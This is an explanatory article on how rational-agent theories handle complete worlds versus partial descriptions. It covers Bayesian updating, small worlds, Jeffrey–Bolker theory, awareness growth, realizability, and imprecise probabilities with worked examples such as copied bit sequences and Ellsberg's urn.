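# Partial world descriptions and complete-world Bayesian models in theories of rational agents

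## What is the difference between a complete world and a partial description?

Theories of rational agency describe how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs, revise them on evidence and act on them. The best-developed is the Bayesian theory. A Bayesian agent starts with hypotheses about its surroundings, assigns each a probability, updates the probabilities as it makes observations, and chooses the action with the best expected result. In the usual form of the theory, each hypothesis must specify the probability of everything the agent could observe.

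Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have also built models that leave some questions open. Imprecise probability replaces a single probability distribution with a set of distributions. Infra-Bayesianism, a newer framework that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research, extends that idea to agents that learn by acting. Partial logics allow a sentence to be neither true nor false. Situation semantics describes limited parts of the world rather than the whole, and some forecasters learn from hypotheses that predict only part of the data.

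### Worlds, events and priors

The standard picture begins with possible worlds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, a world specifies all and only the features that matter in the context, rather than the full history of a possible reality. If Sophia wonders who will be the next mayor of Vienna, each of her worlds must name a mayor but need not specify whether the mayor is left-handed. A complete world, in this sense, settles every question that can be expressed in the agent's language or model, while a partial description settles some and leaves others open. Completeness is therefore relative to a language. For example, a language with a single yes-or-no question has just two complete worlds.

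An event is a set of worlds. If each world is a sequence of four bits, there are sixteen worlds, and the event "bit 2 repeats bit 1 and bit 4 repeats bit 3" is the set {0000, 0011, 1100, 1111}. "Not" corresponds to the worlds outside a set, "and" to the overlap of two sets, and "or" to their union. An event with several worlds is a partial description, so Bayesian models have always been able to represent one kind of vagueness.

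A hypothesis is one candidate account of how the agent's observations arise, and it gives every event a probability. The prior consists of the probabilities that the agent gives its hypotheses before it observes anything. When evidence e arrives, Bayes' rule sets the new probability of each hypothesis h:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Suppose an agent has two hypotheses about a stream of bits. Under the first, every bit is an independent toss of a fair coin. Under the second, only the odd-numbered bits are such tosses, and each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it. The agent gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and then sees 001100001100. That string has a probability of 1/4096 under the first hypothesis and 1/64 under the second, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of the second from 0.1 to about 0.88.

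Belief connects to action through expected utility. For each act, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by the probability of the state that leads to it, and adds up the results. A bet that gains $2 if bit 13 is a 1 and loses $1 if it is a 0 is worth 50 cents to this agent, because both hypotheses treat bit 13 as a fair toss. This case is easy because accepting the bet does not affect the bit. When an act bears on the state of the world, decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use in the sum.

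An agent that acts more than once needs a policy, a rule that fixes what it does after every possible history of observations. If an agent chooses between two actions, receives a one-bit observation, and then chooses between the two actions again, it has two options for each act but eight policies. It has two possible first actions and two possible responses to each of the two observations, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 combinations.

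Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses and has positive prior weight. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. Classic proofs that a Bayesian agent's predictions converge on the truth rely on realizability, as *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the opening post of an introduction to infra-Bayesianism, explains.

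### One sequence, three kinds of openness

In one example, every even bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, and the agent knows nothing about the odd bits. They might come from a coin, from the digits of some constant, or from an opponent who watches the agent's forecasts. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter posed this case in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), remarking that every child would soon notice the repetition. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) illustrates the pattern with the twelve bits above.

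The example looks contrived, but Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, point out that ordinary classification has the same shape. A program that recognises characters receives an image, then the character it shows, then another image, and so on. The character follows from the image by a fairly simple rule, while the stream of images may follow no rule that anyone could write down. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the case of sorting black-and-white films from colour films. The sorting should be easy to learn, yet it is unclear what a realistic probability distribution over films would even be. Learning such a rule is a separate problem from stating it, and the three ways of leaving the odd bits open already differ in what they state. After those twelve bits they give these answers:

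| Way of leaving the odd bits open | "Bit 13 is 1" | "Bit 14 equals bit 13" |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse description with one probability distribution | a single number, such as 1/2 | probability 1 |
| Set of distributions with no weights among them | every number from 0 to 1 | probability 1 in every member |
| Truth-value gap | neither true nor false | true |

Bayesian models can also express coarse descriptions, as events. The rule about even bits is the set of all infinite sequences that obey it, and an agent can be certain of that event without knowing which sequence is the real one. The rule doesn't determine the probability that bit 13 is 1, which depends on how the agent's prior spreads probability over those sequences. The principle of indifference, which splits probability evenly when the evidence favours no alternative, gives 1/2. A different prior treats the odd bits as tosses of one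 coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely. This leads to Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the count of 1s so far and divides by the number of tosses plus two. The six odd bits so far include two 1s, so the probability is 3/8.

A single probability also doesn't show what evidence it is based on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a weathered coin from an archaeological dig with a euro that extensive testing has shown to be fair. An agent's probability for heads is 1/2 in both cases and she should accept the same bets on both, even though she knows the euro's chance of heads and not the old coin's. Brian Skyrms and Hannes Leitgeb reply that the difference appears when she learns more, since a few tosses could greatly change her probability for the old coin but not for the euro.

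Indifference also has a problem, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The chance that the next ten odd bits include a 1 is 1023/1024 if each odd bit is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, but 1/2 if one divides the probability evenly between "they include a 1" and "they do not".

An agent might try to avoid the number by dropping the odd-numbered bits from its language, so that its only basic events are "pair 1 matches", "pair 2 matches" and so on. Each gets probability 1, and "bit 13 is 1" is no longer an event. But once bit 13 matters, the agent has to extend its probabilities to the larger language, and infinitely many distributions over full sequences agree with the probabilities it already had. It can either choose one of these distributions, which brings back the arbitrary number, or keep them all and have a set of distributions instead of a single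 one.

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) calls such a set an incomplete model. The set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. (Kosoy numbers the bits from zero, so the copies there are the odd bits.) In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), a model gives a lower and an upper bound, at each history, on the probability that the next bit is 1. For the repeated bits, the bounds before an odd bit are 0 and 1, and before an even bit both bounds equal the bit just seen. A distribution belongs to the model if its forecasts stay within the bounds at every history to which it gives positive probability. The members include distributions whose odd bits come from a fair coin, from a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, or from one fixed sequence that no program could generate. Every member is complete and gives a definite probability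 that bit 13 is 1, but the model contains no weights ranking one member above another.

Averaging over the set would turn it back into a single distribution. In AXRP's podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Daniel Filan asked Kosoy what would be lost by averaging. Kosoy first raised a technical objection, that it is very unclear what such an average means in an infinite-dimensional space. The choice also matters in practice. Under a single distribution, the bet on bit 13 has one expected value, which is 50 cents if the probability of a 1 is 1/2 and 12.5 cents if it is 3/8. Across the whole set, the expected value ranges from a loss of $1 to a gain of $2, so the agent needs a further rule to decide whether to accept the bet.

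Truth-value gaps can arise without probabilities. *Possibility Semantics* (Holliday, 2024) replaces worlds with "possibilities", which may be partial. One of its examples is the collection of all finite strings of 0s and 1s. Each string determines the answers to finitely many yes-or-no questions, and none determines the answers to all of them. A longer string refines any shorter string that it begins with. If we keep only the strings that obey the copying rule, some extensions of the earlier twelve-bit string have a 1 in place 13 and others have a 0, so "bit 13 is 1" is neither true nor false at the twelve-bit string.

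"Bit 13 is 1 or bit 13 is 0" is still true. Holliday counts an "or" sentence as true at a string when every extension of the string has a further extension that makes one side of the sentence true, and any string that satisfies the rule can be extended to a thirteenth bit. "Bit 14 equals bit 13" is true in the same way, so the description settles that the two bits match without settling what they are. Some other logics with gaps leave "p or not p" open whenever p is open.

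Sets of distributions and truth-value gaps are easy to confuse because neither gives a single probability for bit 13. With a set of distributions, bit 13 still has a definite value in each complete world, but the agent doesn't commit to a single probability for each value. A description with a truth-value gap contains no value for bit 13. An agent can also combine devices by giving prior weights to several hypotheses, each of which is a set of distributions.

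### Agents inside the world they model

Agents need partial models because they often cannot store complete ones. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain why. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, interacting with it only through button presses and pixels. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the real world and is part of the environment she wants to influence. She is made of the same material as the rest of it, and her own choice is one of the facts about it. Because she is smaller than the environment, she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. An agent in Emmy's position is called an embedded agent.

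Alexei's formal counterpart is AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which weighs up every computable environment but is not itself computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that realizability fails when one AIXI's environment contains another AIXI, because that environment is outside the class the first one considers.

*Embedded World-Models*, an essay by Demski and Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a fully detailed model of the world would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent itself. The essay acknowledges that a small agent might get around this by holding the exact laws of physics and the starting state of the universe, while being able to work out only roughly what follows from them. But that is not what Bayesians usually mean by knowing something, since a Bayesian agent knows every consequence of its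 beliefs.

Embedded agents face three problems that can test both complete and partial models. One is self-reference, which arises when an agent has beliefs about its own beliefs. Suppose whoever picks the odd bits first reads the agent's probability that bit 13 is 1, then sets the bit to 1 exactly when that probability is below 1/2. If the probability is below 1/2, the bit is certain to be 1, so the probability should have been 1. If it is 1/2 or more, the bit is certain to be 0, so the probability should have been 0. A framework passes this test if it gives the agent stable and informative beliefs about such a bit.

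Another case is prediction of the agent. In a Newcomb-like problem, the outcomes depend on a prediction of the agent's policy, often one made before the agent acted. These problems test how well an agent does when others have predicted it. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* connects them to the limits of self-modelling. Suppose a predictor called Omega can model an agent called Bob without error. Bob cannot do the same for Omega, because his model of Omega would have to include a flawless model of himself. Some proposals make two changes to the standard picture at once. They let the agent leave details of the predictor open, and they have it choose a whole policy instead of a single act. Either change could account for a better result, so the two need to be considered separately.

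An embedded agent, which treats its own action as an event in the world, has to evaluate actions that, by its own model, it will not take. Demski and Garrabrant describe a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, Bayesian conditioning leaves the value of taking the $10 undefined, because the calculation divides by a probability of zero. The agent needs another account of what would happen if it took the $10, and the $10 has to be the better choice under that account.

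## How much must a Bayesian agent's hypotheses specify?

Embedded agents are too small to store a complete model of their surroundings, but a Bayesian can reply that they don't need one, because a probability distribution doesn't require a list of complete worlds. The agent can group together worlds that differ only in irrelevant ways, or use a mathematical framework that doesn't include complete worlds. It can also store a compact model and compute probabilities from it as questions arise.

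### Small worlds

Leonard Savage (1972), who gave Bayesian decision theory its best-known axioms in *Foundations of Statistics*, did not expect anyone to describe the whole universe. He uses "the world" for whatever object a person is uncertain about, and "state" for a description of that object that leaves out nothing relevant. If each egg is either good or rotten, one egg can be a world with two states, and a dozen eggs can be a world with 4,096. Suppose one egg in the dozen is brown. "The brown egg is rotten" is then a complete description of the world containing only that egg, but a partial description of the dozen-egg world, where it is true in 2,048 states. Moving to the smaller world drops distinctions between states without ruling any of them out.

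When a description lacks a relevant detail, Savage splits its states. In his example, a man must decide whether to break a sixth egg, which may be rotten, into a bowl that holds five good ones. If he also doesn't know whether one bad egg spoils a six-egg omelette, the problem has four states instead of two.

Savage objected to using the entire history of the universe as the world for every decision, even though a larger world does no harm in principle. He thought this world was too vague to use, and he doubted that anyone could make it precise without making it less than universal. He also thought it was impractical. His theory treats all of a person's later choices as parts of one policy, chosen now, which he summed up with the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to its extreme, this would have everyone choose a policy for the rest of their life in minute detail. Savage called that "utterly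 ridiculous", because nobody can plan even a picnic that way. People have to isolate problems small enough to survey, and he could give no general rule for doing so.

The economist Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reads these remarks as limiting the whole theory, and writes that Savage thought it ridiculous to apply it outside a small world. This overstates the passage, in which Savage condemns only planning carried to extremes, but Binmore's argument doesn't depend on the quotation. A person's first judgements are seldom consistent. To make them consistent, she imagines each piece of evidence she might receive, asks what she would then believe, and revises her judgements until they fit together. In a small world she can finish this work before any evidence arrives, and applying Bayes' rule then gives the beliefs she has already settled on. In a large world,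 such as scientific research, she cannot even guess which possibilities will later seem worth considering. If something happens that she hadn't thought through, she would be foolish not to reconsider her judgements, and her new conclusion may differ from the one that Bayes' rule gives.

Small worlds can also distort probabilities. Savage imagines a man, Jones, choosing among lottery tickets whose prizes are a sedan, a convertible, a thousand dollars or nothing. The small world treats each prize as a fixed good, but the value of the convertible depends on things outside the lottery, such as whether Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm.

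Suppose Jones gives the holiday a probability of 1/2, and owning the convertible is worth 3 units to him if he gets the holiday and 1 unit if he does not. A ticket that wins him a convertible if he gets the holiday is worth 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 units to him, and a ticket that wins him one if he does not is worth 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 units. An observer who thinks the convertible is worth the same to Jones either way will conclude from this three-to-one ratio that he gives the holiday a probability of 3/4.

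Savage proved that choices in a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still yield probabilities that are wrong in this way. The problem disappears if the events in the small world have no bearing on what the prizes are worth, as with numbered tickets drawn from a drum. He thought people were unlikely to go wrong in practice, but he found no way to check without relying on the larger world that the small one was meant to replace.

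### An algebra with no complete worlds

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised a decision theory that does not require a most detailed level of description. In *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967), Ethan Bolker worked on the theory's mathematical foundations, including the conditions under which numerical utilities and probabilities exist.

In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, beliefs and preferences both apply to propositions. Savage had given "a refreshing swim with friends" as an example of a consequence, something with a value of its own. The philosopher John Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that the value of the swim depends on the chance of getting cramp, and that the value of a swim with cramp depends on the chance of drowning. The theory therefore values a proposition at the average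 of the ways it could come true. If A₁ and A₂ cannot both be true, and A is the proposition "A₁ or A₂", then

U(A) = [P(A₁) × U(A₁) + P(A₂) × U(A₂)] / P(A)

Suppose one swim in a hundred causes cramp, a swim without cramp is worth 10, and a swim with cramp is worth −100. A swim is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 on average. The −100 is also an average, which could come from a 1% chance of drowning, worth −10,000, and a 99% chance of reaching the shore, worth 0.

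Under Bolker's axioms this process has no end. An algebra is a collection of propositions that includes every proposition one can form from its members with "not" and "or". Bolker's algebra is atomless, which means that for every proposition that could be true, there is a more specific one that could also be true. Propositions about finitely many bits of an infinite sequence have this property. For example, "the first twelve bits are 001100001100" becomes more specific if we add the thirteenth bit. (Bolker's algebra must also contain the "or" of infinitely many propositions, which this example does not.) A complete world would be a proposition that could be true and that nothing could make more specific, so an atomless algebra has none. One can still think of propositions as sets of worlds, as Broome does, but no proposition in the algebra picks out a single world.

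The Jeffrey–Bolker framework can also represent the agent's own acts as propositions. In Savage's theory an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state, so acts are not part of any state and have no probabilities. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* adds that Savage's agent has to rank every such function, including one that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't, even if she thinks that no act could have those results. In the Jeffrey–Bolker algebra, "I will pick up the pen" is a proposition like any other, with a probability and a value, and the agent can leave out whatever she considers impossible. The framework represents an agent's beliefs and values, and it is compatible with several rules for choosing among acts.

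Attaching values to propositions also helps with some goals that no program could evaluate world by world. Suppose an agent gains 10 points if it presses a button on any day, and loses 10 if it never does. A program that reads through the full history can never confirm that the button stays unpressed, because a press could still come later. But the agent only needs a probability that it will ever press the button to calculate its expected score. Suppose it initially assigns probability 1/2 to never pressing, 1/4 to pressing on the first day, 1/8 to the second, and so on. Its expected score is then 0. After three days without a press, the probability that it will ever press is 1/9, and its expected score is about −7.8.

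This works because the distribution is convenient. If the press instead came on the day that a randomly chosen program halts, no program could compute the probability of an eventual press to arbitrary accuracy.

### Models smaller than the worlds they describe

In *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell treat the common picture of a Bayesian agent as a description of how it behaves. In that picture, the agent lists every possible world, checks each against every observation, and averages over all of them before it acts. Wentworth and Lorell think the agent could produce the same behaviour by other means.

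A Bayesian agent could use a causal diagram, which records the variables that each variable directly depends on. Thirty yes-or-no variables give just over a billion complete worlds. If each variable depends directly on at most two others, the diagram needs at most four numbers per variable, or 120 in all, to determine the probability of every world. Diagrams can also call one another, as functions in a program do, so a few lines of code can describe an infinite diagram.

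An agent can also update its beliefs and make choices using only part of its model. Most observations should leave most of the model unchanged. Seeing a bird fly past the window, for instance, gives the agent no information about the price of petrol. To choose between a lamb karahi and a burrito for lunch, the agent needs only the difference in expected utility between them, and nearly everything it cares about is the same either way. Many of the links in its model run through latent variables, which it infers because it cannot observe them directly. For example, someone who notices that things with bark also tend to have leaves and roots may explain the pattern by supposing that they are all trees.

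Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that updating a large model this way is an open problem. They also expect a realistic agent to store the results of earlier calculations. These results can contradict each other until the agent notices and resolves the conflict, so its beliefs will sometimes not form a single coherent distribution.

A Bayesian agent can therefore leave most worlds unlisted, but it must still assign a probability to every event in its algebra. The diagram's 120 numbers determine the probability of every event involving the thirty variables, whether or not the agent has considered it. In Bolker's algebra, every proposition has a probability, however many finer propositions lie below it. In the sequence whose even bits copy the odd ones, an agent with no view about the odd bits must still assign a single probability to "bit 13 is 1" if that event is in its algebra.

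This requirement comes from Savage's and Bolker's assumption that, given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. For example, the agent can compare a prize it wins if bit 13 is a 1 with the same prize won if a coin of known bias lands heads. As the coin's probability of heads increases, the agent's preference must switch from the bit to the coin at some point, and the coin's probability of heads at that point is the agent's probability that bit 13 is a 1.

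Bolker's theory does not use such imaginary bets. If an agent is indifferent between two incompatible propositions, A and B, we can test whether she finds them equally probable by using a third proposition, C, that is incompatible with both and that she prefers to them. If she is also indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", then A and B have the same probability for her, since otherwise the more probable one would lower the average value of its combination with C further. Preferences in this theory do not always determine a unique probability function, but any function that fits them gives each proposition one number.

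Savage considered letting some pairs of options be incomparable. This would fit the experience of being undecided, which people may not want to call indifference. He guessed that this approach would be "a blind alley losing much in power", but thought only an enthusiastic attempt could settle the matter.

### Should beliefs be about propositions at all?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2024 that a more basic problem is the assumption that ideal reasoning uses propositions that are either true or false. "There is a grocery store 500 metres from my house" can be roughly true even though it is strictly false. "There is water in the refrigerator" is true if the refrigerator contains only an eggplant, since its cells contain water, but it would mislead anyone who wanted a drink.

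A valid argument from true premises always reaches a true conclusion, but if a premise is only nearly true, the conclusion may not be even nearly true. Ngo's central example is the shape of the Earth. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and "all points on the surface of a sphere are equally far from its centre" is exactly true. Together they imply that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from the Earth's centre, and so that there are no mountains.

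Ngo therefore prefers to judge a model as a whole. The statement about distances is exactly true within the spherical model, which is closer to the truth than a flat one. The spherical model is useful for astronomy but very bad for deciding where to ski. On this view, Bayesianism covers the special case in which somebody has already built all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is fully true. Ngo admitted in 2024 to having no definition of a model's degree of truth, and returned to the subject with a proposal in 2026.

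Wentworth agreed that people reason with large models but saw no need for degrees of truth. The claim about the grocery store is off by some distance, which a Bayesian can measure in metres. "Water" means different things in different contexts, and a degree of truth doesn't identify which meaning the speaker intended. A Bayesian can represent the meaning with a latent variable and treat the rest of the conversation as evidence about it.

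Ngo responded with the example of a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in a hundred years, but who has never considered whether people uploaded to computers or frozen for later revival would count as extinct. There may be no fact about which of these cases the friend meant to count as extinction. Wentworth answered that the latent variable can remain uncertain even after the agent has learned every physical fact about the world, including the friend. The mathematics does not require a latent variable to correspond to anything physical.

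The Bayesian framework can accommodate vagueness, but the agent has to divide its probability among the possible meanings of "extinct". If all the physical facts together don't settle that division, nothing could show that a 70–30 split is better than a 60–40 split.

Wentworth also granted that Bayesianism itself offers almost no help in solving these problems, which leaves another of Ngo's complaints unanswered. If every doctorate in fundamental physics had produced even one bit of usable evidence about how to unify quantum theory with general relativity, physicists would have unified them long ago. Most of the work is in constructing theories, and Bayes' rule can only weigh theories that already exist.

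### Possibilities nobody had thought of

Philosophers call the discovery of a new possibility "awareness growth". In *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, Romanovskiy (2022) describes someone deciding between Surinamese, Indonesian and Italian food for dinner who has forgotten about the Mexican restaurant nearby.

Suppose instead that a friend is choosing the restaurant, and that the diner gives these three options probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. These add up to 1, so when the diner thinks of the Mexican restaurant, no probability remains for it and it gets 0. Evidence cannot change this, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by another number, and the result is still 0. A nineteenth-century physicist who had divided all the probability among the known theories would have had the same problem on hearing of general relativity.

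One reply is that an ideal agent assigns a probability to every possible proposition from the start, including theories no one has thought of yet. Such an agent never discovers a new possibility, so it can't serve as a guide for people who discover them.

A more modest remedy is to reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above". To apply Bayes' rule, the agent then has to say how likely the evidence would be if the truth were a theory nobody has formulated. Romanovskiy argues that the agent should not assign a number to either this likelihood or the catch-all's prior. He favours a proposal by Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn that leaves both indefinite. The catch-all is then an event without a definite probability, which the standard theory does not allow.

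The agent can also wait until its awareness grows and then change its probabilities as little as possible. Reverse Bayesianism does this by keeping the ratios between the old options' probabilities fixed. If the diner gives the Mexican restaurant 1/5, the others keep their old proportions and get 2/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The rule doesn't determine how much the new option should get, and it sometimes gives the wrong ratios. Suppose the diner remembers that the Mexican restaurant is cheap, and only then realises that the friend may care about price. If the Italian restaurant is cheap too, its probability should rise relative to that of the Surinamese one. Romanovskiy gives counterexamples that build on one by Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, and concludes that the rule has exceptions but can still be part of a general procedure for revising beliefs.

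### What guarantees of learning assume

If realizability holds, an agent doesn't need new hypotheses. Suppose the true hypothesis has prior weight w. The agent then assigns any sequence of observations at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis assigns it. A forecaster's surprise at an outcome, measured in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave it. The agent's total surprise therefore exceeds that of someone who knew the true hypothesis by at most log₂(1/w) bits. If w is 1/1024, the excess is at most 10 bits over all time, so predictions much worse than that person's must become rare.

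David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the stronger result that the agent's forecasts of the entire future converge on the true ones. This holds only for the policy the agent actually follows, so the agent may remain wrong forever about what would have happened under a different policy.

Part of the guarantee holds without realizability. The inequality applies to every hypothesis with positive weight, true or false, so the agent's total surprise is never much greater than that of its best hypothesis. How useful this is depends on how well the best hypothesis predicts.

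Laplace's rule of succession treats a series of coin flips as tosses of one coin of unknown bias. After h heads in N flips, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(N + 2) on the next flip. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, this forecast approaches 1/2. An agent using the rule never notices the pattern, but no fixed bias would predict better in the long run, and a forecast of 1/2 won't lead the agent to make reckless bets.

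Suppose the outcomes come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. At the end of each run, the agent assigns a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that is about to stop occurring.

| Run just finished | Flips so far | Probability that the same outcome comes next | Flips in the next run before the forecast reaches 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 heads | 7 | 6/9 ≈ 0.67 | 3 of 8 |
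| 8 tails | 15 | 11/17 ≈ 0.65 | 5 of 16 |
| 16 heads | 31 | 22/33 ≈ 0.67 | 11 of 32 |
| 32 tails | 63 | 43/65 ≈ 0.66 | 21 of 64 |

The forecast favours the wrong outcome for about a third of each run, and these stretches of error double in length as the runs do. With more data, the agent becomes more confident about the coin's bias, even though its estimate keeps swinging between about 2/3 and 1/3. After 42 flips, eleven tails into the sixth run, its total surprise is 44.4 bits, compared with 42 bits for someone who forecast 1/2 every time.

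One more hypothesis would have prevented this. If the agent had given this exact pattern of doubling runs a prior probability of 1/1000, that probability would have risen to about 98% by the fifteenth flip. But someone has to think of the pattern before the flips begin, and no prior can give positive weight to every sequence the world might produce.

### Hypotheses that cost more than the agent

The agent's own computing power limits which hypotheses it can include. Suppose the agent computes each hypothesis's prediction in every round and then averages them. It must do at least as much computing as its most demanding hypothesis requires. If the environment does more computing per round than the agent can, the agent has no hypothesis that reproduces the environment step by step. An environment that contains the agent is one example, because it does all of the agent's computing and more.

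The limit applies to running time, not length. A few lines of code can describe an enormous computation, as in Wentworth and Lorell's recursive models, but in general the agent has to run the code to find out what the code predicts. The problem doesn't arise for Savage's ideal person, who makes no logical mistakes and could give any digit of pi. Reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, offer one way around the limit.

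One objection to this argument is that an agent can sometimes learn which hypothesis is true without simulating any of them. Suppose someone labels each network of points with a number, using one of two rules. Under the first rule, the label is twice the number of points in the largest group whose members are all linked to each other. Under the second, it is one more than that. Finding the largest such group in a big network can take impossibly long, but a single label shows which rule is in use, because the first rule gives only even numbers and the second only odd ones. The difficulty of learning therefore depends on how varied the set of hypotheses is rather than on how hard each one is to compute. But a learner who has identified the rule still can't predict the next label, only whether it will be odd or even.

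Kosoy accepted the point about variety but considered it mostly immaterial. Kosoy argued that, outside contrived examples, an agent can rarely learn from a set of hypotheses if it cannot feasibly evaluate some of them. For realizability to hold in the real world, the set would have to include an exact description of the universe and still be feasible to learn from. People would also have to be able to write the set down without already knowing almost everything about the universe. Kosoy found it extremely implausible that any set meets all these conditions.

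That is a judgement of plausibility, not a proof, and it concerns exact descriptions of the whole universe. An agent in one of Savage's small worlds needs only a hypothesis that gives the right probabilities for the few states it distinguishes. But the details it leaves out can still affect what it observes. If a hidden machine produces the doubling runs, an agent whose world contains only heads and tails cannot represent the machine, but it will still see a pattern that none of its hypotheses predicts.

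## How do sets of probability distributions represent what an agent leaves open?

In the runs of doubling length, the share of heads keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. An agent that can't find the pattern could at least record those bounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions processes whose frequencies vary within limits as one reason to represent belief by a set of distributions. A more common reason is that the evidence is too limited to favour one probability over nearby values.

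### Lower and upper probabilities

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that represents a single state of belief. The term comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. The set is convex, like Kosoy's incomplete models, and closed, so it includes its boundary. An event's lower probability is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to it, and its upper probability is the largest. In the model of the copied bits, "bit 13 is 1" has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1.

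The same idea applies to expected values. A bet's lower expectation is its smallest expected value under any distribution in the set, and its upper expectation is the largest. For the earlier bet on bit 13, these are −$1 and $2.

The statistician Peter Walley interpreted these numbers as prices. Under this interpretation, described in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018), the agent is willing to buy a gamble for any price below the gamble's lower expectation and sell it for any price above its upper expectation. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and the agent knows only that the chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. The agent will buy the ticket for less than 28 cents and sell it for more than 70 cents, but it need not do either at prices in between. An agent with a single probability of 1/2 would buy below 50 cents and sell above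 50 cents, so it would take one side of the bet at any price other than 50 cents.

Levi distinguished two reasons for using a set of distributions. An agent might have a definite probability that it cannot identify by introspection, or it might have no definite probability. He thought the second case was the interesting one. Walley added that a set may describe only some of the agent's dispositions to bet, and he thought most models were incomplete in this way.

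A set can also leave open how two events are related. Suppose the evidence gives rain a probability of 0.7 and a train strike a probability of 0.6, but doesn't bear on whether they tend to occur together. The probability of both is then between 0.3 and 0.6. An agent with a single distribution has to choose a number in that range. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.42, but this assumes that rain and strikes are independent, which the evidence doesn't show.

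Convexity makes some judgements, such as independence, hard to express. Suppose a set contains one distribution that gives two events a probability of 1/3 each and another that gives them 2/3 each, and the events are independent under both. An equal mixture of the two distributions gives each event a probability of 1/2, but the probability of both events is 5/18, not the 1/4 that independence requires. A convex set that contains the two original distributions must also contain this mixture, under which the events are dependent.

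### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described choices that seem reasonable to many people but that no single probability distribution can explain. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble at random, and each of four bets pays $1 for certain colours.

| Bet | Winning colours | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
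| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. Let r, b and y be an agent's probabilities for the three colours. If the agent maximises expected utility, a preference for I over II means that r > b. A preference for IV over III means that b + y > r + y, and therefore that b > r, which contradicts r > b.

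A credal set fits these preferences if the agent follows the worst-case rule, which selects the option with the highest lower expectation. The set contains every distribution in which r is 1/3 and b and y add up to 2/3. The lower expectations of bets I to IV are 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3 of a dollar, so the agent prefers I to II and IV to III.

The preference for I over II also depends on the agent considering one bet at a time. If it must instead choose one bet from each pair, and the same marble settles both, then I and IV together pay exactly $1 whatever the colour, and so do II and III. The lower expectation of each of these combinations is $1, while that of I with III or II with IV is about 67 cents. An agent that applies the worst-case rule to combinations is therefore indifferent between "I and IV" and "II and III", and no longer has a reason to favour I over II.

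Researchers disagree about how to interpret the choices. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people suspect whoever offers a bet of having an advantage, and use habits that make sense when someone can manipulate the odds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a model with ordinary probabilities can produce Ellsberg's pattern if it includes this suspicion. In some experiments, the pattern has also been less common than researchers usually assume.

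### Three rules for choosing

The worst-case rule is only one way to act on a credal set. Troffaes compares several rules using the coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. The agent chooses one of six options, with payoffs in units of utility.

| Option | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails | Range of expected values | Rules that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | maximality, E-admissibility |
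| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | maximality, E-admissibility |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | maximality, E-admissibility |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | none |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | worst-case rule, maximality |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | none |

The worst-case rule selects option 5, because no other option has a lower expectation as high as 2.35.

Maximality rules out an option only if a single alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Option 5 beats option 4 in this way, and option 1 beats option 6. The other four options remain.

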